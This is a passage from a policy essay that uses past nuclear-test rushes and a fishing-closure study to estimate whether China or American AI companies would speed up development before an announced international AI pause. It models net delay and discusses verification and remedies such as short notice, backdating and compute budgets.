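| United States, 1992–96 | Almost 4 years | Low: 0 to 15 safety tests | High | Falling; none after September 1992 | No nuclear explosions |

The United States in 1975, and later China and France, had a deadline and wanted test results that they couldn't get once the limit began. They also expected the limit to last. The Soviet Union still had plenty of testing to do in 1985, but it could end its moratorium at will. After 1992, the United States again had a deadline but didn't need many more results.

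A long notice period was therefore not enough to cause a rush. The Americans had the longest notice period in the table, after 1992, and held no tests during it. But states can't rush without some notice, because testers need time to prepare. In 1974 American testers took ten months to hold their first large test, and delays at Lop Nur seem to have kept China from testing as fast as it wanted. With only a few months' notice, a state can do little more than hurry through tests that are almost ready.

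Political opposition doesn't explain why some states hurried to test and others did not. France faced at least as much opposition in 1995 as the United States would have, and tested anyway. This may be partly because Chirac, like China's leaders, could expect the criticism to fade once he stopped. A government can rush its tests if it is willing to accept a year of criticism, even if it would not accept the same criticism every year.

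Who is in charge also matters. France's policy changed between Mitterrand's last months and Chirac's first, though its technical needs did not change much. According to The Independent, Chirac wanted to show French independence and avoid being left behind technically, much as de Gaulle did when he held the first French test during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961. A state that prepares late also has more work left when the deadline approaches, and the same article noted that France had been late to realise that a ban might come.

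The rush to test was more visible in some states than in others. Chirac announced in advance how many tests France would conduct, why, and when they would end. China usually said little beforehand until June 1996, when it announced that one more test would follow. The American rush of 1975–76 was the easiest to miss, because the total number of tests stayed the same.

A government therefore seems most likely to sprint when it expects a lasting limit to start on a known date, still has valuable work that the limit would stop, and can prepare that work in time. A sprint is even more likely if a rival is hurrying too, or if leaders expect foreign criticism to pass quickly. China met the main conditions in the 1990s, so its conduct was fairly ordinary for a nuclear power and doesn't point to an unusual disregard for limits.

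### How little the cases can prove

These seven cases can't show how often states hurry before a limit. They are well known partly because of what happened in them, and all involve limits that eventually took effect. States have also expected bans that never came, but such comparisons rarely include those cases.

From 1977, President Carter, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to negotiate a complete test ban. The United States did not speed up its testing, holding 20 tests in 1977, 21 in 1978, 16 in 1979 and 17 in 1980, including those with Britain. The Soviet Union held about a quarter more tests in 1976–80 than in the previous five years, but that total includes civilian explosions and tests from before the talks. Adding this case would weaken the pattern for the United States and leave it unclear for the Soviet Union.

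The cases aren't independent. The United States appears three times and the Soviet Union three times, while China and France faced the same treaty and could watch each other test. Judging how much useful work a state had left is also somewhat circular, since its hurry is part of the evidence that it had something to finish. With so few cases, several explanations fit equally well. American restraint after 1992 could have come from a mature arsenal, diplomacy or the end of the Cold War, all of which arrived at about the same time.

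The threshold treaty is the best single piece of evidence that a known limit can cause a rush of tests, because the large tests can be compared with the small ones. But we can't tell from it how large a rush to expect from another country before a different kind of limit.

### Economic research on announced limits

Economists have studied the same behaviour among companies and landowners. The best-known version is the "green paradox", in which a credible promise of strict climate policy in the future leads owners of fossil fuels to extract them faster now. Suppose that a company can sell a barrel of oil today at price *p*₀ or next year at price *p*₁, when a carbon tax of *t* will apply. If the interest rate is *r* and extraction costs are ignored, it does better to sell today when

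*p*₀ > (*p*₁ − *t*) / (1 + *r*)

At a 5 percent interest rate, a barrel expected to sell for $84 next year is worth $80 today. If today's price is also $80 and there is no tax, the company does equally well selling now or waiting. If it expects a $10 tax next year, that barrel is worth only about $70 today, so it sells now.

*The blue paradox* (McDermott, Meng and colleagues, 2019) measured a rush of this kind among fishing boats in the central Pacific. Kiribati closed the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, which is about the size of California, to commercial fishing on 1 January 2015. People had begun to discuss a full closure online in September 2013, which gave boats about 16 months' notice. The paper used satellite data to compare fishing in the protected area with fishing around two other island groups in Kiribati, where boats caught mostly the same kinds of tuna.

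Fishing followed almost the same course in both areas until September 2013. Then it rose in the area due to close and stayed about the same in the other. The economists estimate that anticipation of the closure increased fishing effort by 130 percent. The extra fishing equaled a year and a half of the fishing that the reserve later prevented. After the closure, fishing in the reserve fell almost to zero.

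McDermott and colleagues found a large response to the expected closure even though no single boat owned the fish. In that situation, economic theory suggests that boats should already have been fishing until it no longer paid to fish more. They mention similar behaviour on land, where some American landowners cut down trees before a protected woodpecker could settle there and trigger restrictions.

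The fishing study is better evidence of cause and effect than most of the nuclear cases because it has a comparison area that the limit did not cover. The pattern is much like the American one in 1974–76, with a rush before the limit followed by compliance. But the 130 percent figure does not show how much faster a government would test weapons. A fishing crew mainly has to consider its profits, while a government also has to consider its allies and rivals. A weapons laboratory can also use what it learned from a last test for decades after the ban begins, while a boat that fishes early gains only one catch.

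## Whether China would speed up before an AI pause

No government has proposed a date for an AI pause. People at AI companies made the best-known proposals of 2026, most of which were for something milder than a halt.

### Who proposes what

In June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic urged the world's leading laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause work on their most advanced models, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The AI blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the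 Frontier* that the signatories want a mechanism ready for later and are not asking anyone to slow down now. OpenAI responded, in a statement thezvi quotes, that the world might need to slow AI progress at some point.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the slowdown to start sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading AI company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. His plan falls short of a pause, since he writes that "pacing does not mean halting model training". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, covers principles for AI legislation.

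Other proposals are more ambitious. The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, has published an international plan called *AI 2040: Plan A*. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers reach a specified level of capability. Other researchers have drafted the full text of an international agreement to prevent superintelligence until someone can build it safely. They accept that the agreement would mean giving up the American lead in AI and that inspections might leak sensitive information.

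### What China has said

In its main public statements, the Chinese government has neither accepted nor rejected a pause. Asked about Amodei's essay on 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", because Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

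The 2026 article from Fudan University mostly discussed why Anthropic, an American company, wanted a pause, and cast doubt on its motives. It noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, days before it called for a pause. Shen Dingli's 1993 article in a Fudan journal, by contrast, had treated the coming test ban as something China had to plan for.

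The US and China agreed at their September summit to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and promised the next exchange by November, while the Chinese government put it in November.

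On 11 November Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's announcement that the two countries had launched a dialogue on AI. Eight days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government appears to have published results from a separate round of the dialogue, and the agreements reported from Shenzhen don't limit AI training.

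Xi sounded more interested in joint safety work than Trump did. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But Xi's words commit China to much less than its October 1993 promise to work for a test ban "no later than 1996", and there is no equivalent deadline for AI.

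### How much delay a sprint would cancel

If a pause lasts *P* months, the notice period is *L* months, and developers work at *s* times their normal pace during that notice period, then

net delay = *P* − (*s* − 1)*L*

During the notice period, developers make *sL* months' worth of normal progress, so they are (*s* − 1)*L* months ahead of schedule when the pause begins. The pause then sets them back *P* months. For example, a 12-month pause after six months at double pace delays progress by only six months. The table shows the net delay, in months, from a 12-month pause for other combinations of pace and notice.

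| Pace during notice | 1 month's notice | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times normal | 11.9 | 11.7 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 9.6 |
| 1.25 times | 11.75 | 11.25 | 10.5 | 9 | 6 |
| 1.5 times | 11.5 | 10.5 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Twice | 11 | 9 | 6 | 0 | −12 |

A year of development at double pace before a one-year pause would cancel the pause completely, and two years would leave developers a year ahead of where they would have been without it. A temporary pause is much easier to cancel out than the test ban, which had no end date. China got some tests done early, but these could never make up for all the tests it gave up.

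Even if a pause delays AI development overall, the sprint before it can bring some dangerous systems forward. Suppose developers would normally build a system that can carry out large cyberattacks on its own ten months after a pause is announced. With six months' notice and double the pace, they would build it after five months, before the pause begins. A system they would normally build after 14 months would arrive after 20.

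The formula assumes that progress stops during the pause. A ban on large training runs would still let researchers improve algorithms and run small experiments. If progress continues at a fraction *q* of its normal pace, then

net delay = (1 − *q*)*P* − (*s* − 1)*L*

Suppose that the computing power used in the largest training runs normally grows fourfold a year, and that better algorithms make it three times as useful each year. These figures roughly match estimates from the early 2020s. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms then account for about 44 percent of the growth. If a 12-month pause stopped only the growth in computing power, it would delay progress by 6.7 months without a sprint beforehand, and by less than a month if it followed a six-month sprint at double pace. In practice *q* might be lower, because researchers often need large experiments to test whether a new algorithm works.

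A sprint may also save less time than it seems to. Overworked teams could neglect longer-term research, and they would need time to install extra chips before they could speed up. If AI developers spent the first three months of a six-month notice period getting ready and doubled their pace for the other three, the net delay would be nine months, instead of six if they had doubled their pace from the start.

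On the other hand, chip factories could keep working during the pause. Developers might then restart with far more computing power and make up some of the lost time. If they progressed at one and a half times their normal pace, they would regain three months in the first half-year.

### The conditions for a sprint

The nuclear states that rushed to test before a limit knew its date, had specific work left to finish, were able to go faster, and would still be able to use the results under the limit.

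AI developers don't have a date for a pause. They may also doubt that one will ever happen, which makes hurrying less attractive. Suppose finishing a model early would cost a company an extra $1 billion, and having it before a pause would be worth $5 billion. Hurrying pays only if the company thinks the chance of a pause is above 20 percent. With Trump publicly against global rules, many companies would probably put the chance over the next year well below that.

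A pause might also follow an accident, with almost no notice. Governments have already interrupted individual companies. Fortune reported that in 2026 Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models.

In 1993 Chinese weapons scientists could say they needed a few more tests for a particular purpose. An AI company usually knows what its next large training run will be, but it has no final run after which it will have what it needs. Developers would therefore always have something to hurry through before a pause, and might be less willing to stop once the pause began than China was in 1996.

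The results of a sprint would probably last, because a company can copy a finished model and use it for years. Rivals normally release something better soon, but they could not during a pause on training, so the company with the best model at the start would keep its advantage. Amodei thinks progress has sped up mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. A model finished just before the pause could help the company's researchers during it, which would raise *q*. A pause that also covered deployment would remove much of the reward for sprinting, but it would hurt customers and be harder to agree on.

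### State laboratories and private companies

The Chinese government ran the nuclear weapons laboratories, set the test schedule and negotiated the treaty. In AI, private companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek compete with one another and with American companies. If each company expected a pause to freeze the rankings for a year, it would have its own reason to get ahead before the pause began, even without an order from Beijing.

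This is a prisoner's dilemma. All the companies might prefer a normal pace to an expensive rush, but each would gain by rushing if the others did not, and would fall behind if it alone held back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the American laboratories in much the same position, with none able to slow down alone without falling behind.

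However, competition also leaves companies less room to speed up. China tested less than once a year in the 1980s, so doubling its pace took only one more test a year. A company already racing its rivals has probably hired most of the researchers and bought most of the chips it can afford. I expect private competition to make a speed-up before a pause more likely but smaller.

Chinese AI companies' main reserve is the computing power they use to serve customers. Suppose a company uses half its chips for research and half for customers. If it moves half of the customer chips to research, its research computing power rises by 50 percent, but it loses half its capacity to serve paying customers. Few companies would do this for long. The Chinese government could compensate them, or order several companies to pool their chips for one large training run, though it could take months to make a pooled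 system work.

### Whether China could double its pace

China has far less computing power than the United States. An opinion piece, The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. Even if China doubled its capacity and the United States added none, China would have only 40 percent as much as the United States.

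China would also struggle to double its capacity within months. Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was the best that China could buy with a licence. He said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own chips, and he thought China was "probably many years behind". On 16 November the United States restricted exports that had let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other countries. The new rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

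Chinese companies could order many more H200s if they expected a pause, but the American government would have to license the sales and could slow a Chinese speed-up by refusing. It has much less control over chips made in China or already there.

Doubling China's computing power would probably less than double its pace of research, because researchers also need ideas, data and time to interpret experiments. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the pace rises with the square root of computing power. Doubling computing power would then make China's research about 1.4 times as fast, and a 12-month pause with six months' notice would still delay it by about 9.5 months. Doubling the pace would require four times as much computing power.

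A country behind the frontier can move faster by copying. In September American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts at distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. Copying needs fewer chips than original research, so Chinese developers might double their pace for a while as they caught up, but copying would help them much less to surpass the best American models.

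Observers disagree about how far behind China is. Bessent's "many years" referred to chips, while the Associated Press reported in September that by some measures Chinese models were as capable as American ones. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

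Whether China would speed up also depends on what the pause bans. Suppose China is eight months behind and the pause bans only models more capable than the best American one. Chinese companies could continue at their normal pace for eight months before reaching that limit, so they would have little reason to speed up beforehand. A ban on all large training runs would keep them eight months behind. That would give them a strong reason to hurry before the ban began, and their government might refuse the pause. A Chinese weapons scientist similarly complained that the test ban had locked in the American and Russian lead.

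### Chips bought before export controls

The closest evidence from AI is how Chinese companies have bought chips when they expected the United States to cut them off. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new American controls. About $1 billion was for delivery that year and $4 billion for 2024. In October, before Nvidia could deliver the 2024 orders, the United States extended its controls to the A800, the chip the companies had been buying.

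In April 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of another Nvidia chip, the H20, in the first three months of the year. That month the United States began to require licences for it. Nvidia later reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter before the new rule stopped deliveries, and said it could not ship another $2.5 billion's worth. Orders are therefore a poor measure of how many chips China stockpiled.

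Chinese companies had reasons besides fear of controls to place these orders. Demand for AI chips was growing quickly everywhere, and in early 2025 the success of DeepSeek's cheap models made many Chinese companies want to run them. The H200 orders in 2026 also count against the idea that China always stockpiles before a limit, since Chinese companies bought fewer of these chips than they were allowed to even as American controls were tightening again.

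An embargo also gives a buyer different incentives from an agreed pause. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the aim of the American controls as slowing Chinese companies' development of advanced models. American companies continued theirs. A Chinese company that buys early is resisting a rival's policy and breaks no promise made by its own government. Under an agreed pause, both countries would stop, and a Chinese rush beforehand might lead the Americans to delay or abandon the agreement.

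Companies stockpile chips so that they can use them after an embargo begins, but before a pause they would want to finish training their models. Extra chips would be of little use during a ban on large training runs, though they would help afterwards. The purchases therefore show that Chinese companies respond to expected limits, but they don't show how much faster the companies could train models.

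### What outsiders could verify

Large training runs need thousands of advanced chips, a lot of electricity and cooling equipment. Outsiders can look for new data centres in satellite images and for unusual power use. They can also trace many of the chips, since few companies make the most advanced ones. A completely new site large enough to train a frontier model would be hard to hide.

It is much harder to see what a known data centre is doing. A company can use the same chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, and the two can look similar from outside. It might also split a training run among several sites. Unlike a large nuclear explosion, a training run produces no signal that distant stations can detect. Inspectors would need access to the computers or to trustworthy records of their use.

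Small experiments and better software would be even harder to detect. A few researchers can test an idea on a small number of chips, and someone can memorize a useful algorithm and take it home. Even a small nuclear test, like the one alleged in June 2020, shakes the ground. Small AI experiments may also undermine a limit more than small nuclear tests do, because a series of them might find a method that reduces the computing power needed for every later training run.

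Amodei's embedded evaluators could check much more than satellites can, because they would see training systems and talk to staff. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But China fought hard in Geneva to limit inspections and foreign intelligence, and it would probably object to foreign evaluators inside its AI companies. It might prefer Chinese evaluators, but American officials would be reluctant to trust them.

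IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Even for the more modest incident channel, Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a system for making its own companies report serious incidents.

### Ways to limit a sprint

The simplest way to limit a rush before a pause is to give short notice. The American chip rule of 16 November 2026 took effect three days after the Commerce Department announced it. With three days' notice, even developers working at double pace would gain only three days. But one government can issue an export rule alone, while a pause would need at least two governments to agree. Talks would probably take months, and companies would start to expect a limit before it was announced. Short notice might also force developers to abandon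 expensive training runs halfway through.

Governments could reduce this problem by building the inspection system before setting a date for the pause. The July letter asks for something close to this. The preparations would still suggest that a pause was coming, but companies would not know when.

Another remedy is to backdate the limit to its announcement. Governments often do this with tax changes so that nobody can rush through a deal before the law passes. For AI, they could ban companies from using any model that exceeds the limit and finished training after the announcement. A company would then gain little by finishing such a model during the notice period.

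This would work better for models than for knowledge. Governments could order a company to lock away a model, but researchers would remember what they learned from building it. Inspectors would also need reliable records of which models existed on the day of the announcement, and companies would have a reason to falsify the dates. Some companies would object that their expensive training runs were legal when they began.

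Both remedies would be easier if each country declared its large data centres and advanced chips well before anyone agreed to a pause, because inspectors would then have a baseline for spotting a sudden build-up. The United States already has records of the chips it has licensed for export, but not of smuggled chips or those made in China.

China might fear that Washington would use the declarations to find new targets for export controls. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked in the Los Angeles Times what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. American companies would worry about secrecy too. I still think chip accounting is the most useful early step, because governments can improve partial records over time but can't reconstruct a baseline after a sprint has begun.

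Governments could also limit total computing power instead of only setting a date, much as a Chinese participant suggested a quota of 20 nuclear tests in 1993. Suppose a developer normally uses 100 units of computing power a month for training. A budget of 600 units over 18 months would allow six months at the normal pace or three at double pace, so hurrying would not increase the total. The budget would have to start before developers sped up, and it would not limit gains from better algorithms.

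Finally, they could make the pause longer. If they wanted 12 months of net delay and expected development to run at double pace for six months beforehand, they would need an 18-month pause. This option requires the fewest new institutions and procedures, but governments and companies would probably resist the extra six months. It would also do nothing about dangerous systems that arrived during the sprint.

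### The case for and against a Chinese sprint

The strongest case for expecting China to speed up before an AI pause rests on its past behaviour and its wish to catch up. China tested faster when it expected a ban, and its companies placed large chip orders when they feared American controls. Chhabra (2025), in testimony to the US Senate, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap in AI. Anthropic has urged democracies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. If Chhabra and Anthropic are right about China's aims, its leaders would be unlikely to let the last months before a pause go by without speeding up, since the pause might keep their country in second place.

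Chhabra and Anthropic were arguing for chip controls, not predicting how China would behave before a pause. American AI companies also benefit when Washington treats China as a threat, a point that Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* makes about technology executives who tell the government that America must win. Their interests are a reason to doubt what they say about Chinese intentions, but not the figures on computing power.

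The best argument against a speed-up is that China lacks the means. Bessent described few chip orders and a long lag in chipmaking, which suggests that Chinese companies could not quickly double their pace. He too was defending American policy, but his claims still make a large speed-up seem less likely. China also has no date to work towards, and its competing companies probably have less slack than the weapons laboratories had in the 1980s.

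If, as McGuire thinks, China believes it can catch up, it has a reason to speed up before a freeze, but also a reason to reject one and keep competing. Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, thinks American rhetoric makes cooperation less likely. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, he argues that China can't be expected to negotiate after Amodei has called it a "grave danger". He would rather emphasise what both countries stand to lose.

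If Beijing did accept a pause with a set start date, I would expect Chinese companies to speed up beforehand, but by well under a factor of two over six months. They might speed up more if they could copy American models freely or if the government pooled their chips. With two or three years' notice, the gain could be much larger, because they would have time to build more data centres and chip factories.

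### American companies could sprint first

American companies would have at least as much reason to hurry as their Chinese rivals, and they would be better able to, because they have most of the world's AI computing power. A ceiling on capability would also affect them first. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", so his government might encourage them to extend their lead before a pause. Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that even Amodei thinks the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own.

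*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi, argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can set an example of responsible practice, and that this encourages others to race too. A company that sincerely wants a pause could use the same reasoning to speed up beforehand, since whoever leads when the pause begins might have more influence over the rules.

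American companies speeding up before a pause could also lead China to do the same. Chinese commentators already suspect that calls for a slowdown are meant to contain China. If American companies announced unusually large training runs during the notice period, Chinese leaders might conclude that the pause was a way to lock in the gains from those runs, and either tell their own companies to hurry or refuse to sign.

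Outsiders might not notice an American sprint until it was well under way. In 1975 and 1976 the United States rushed through its large nuclear tests, but its total number of tests barely changed. An AI company could similarly move chips from serving customers to training without much changing its total number of chips or its electricity use.
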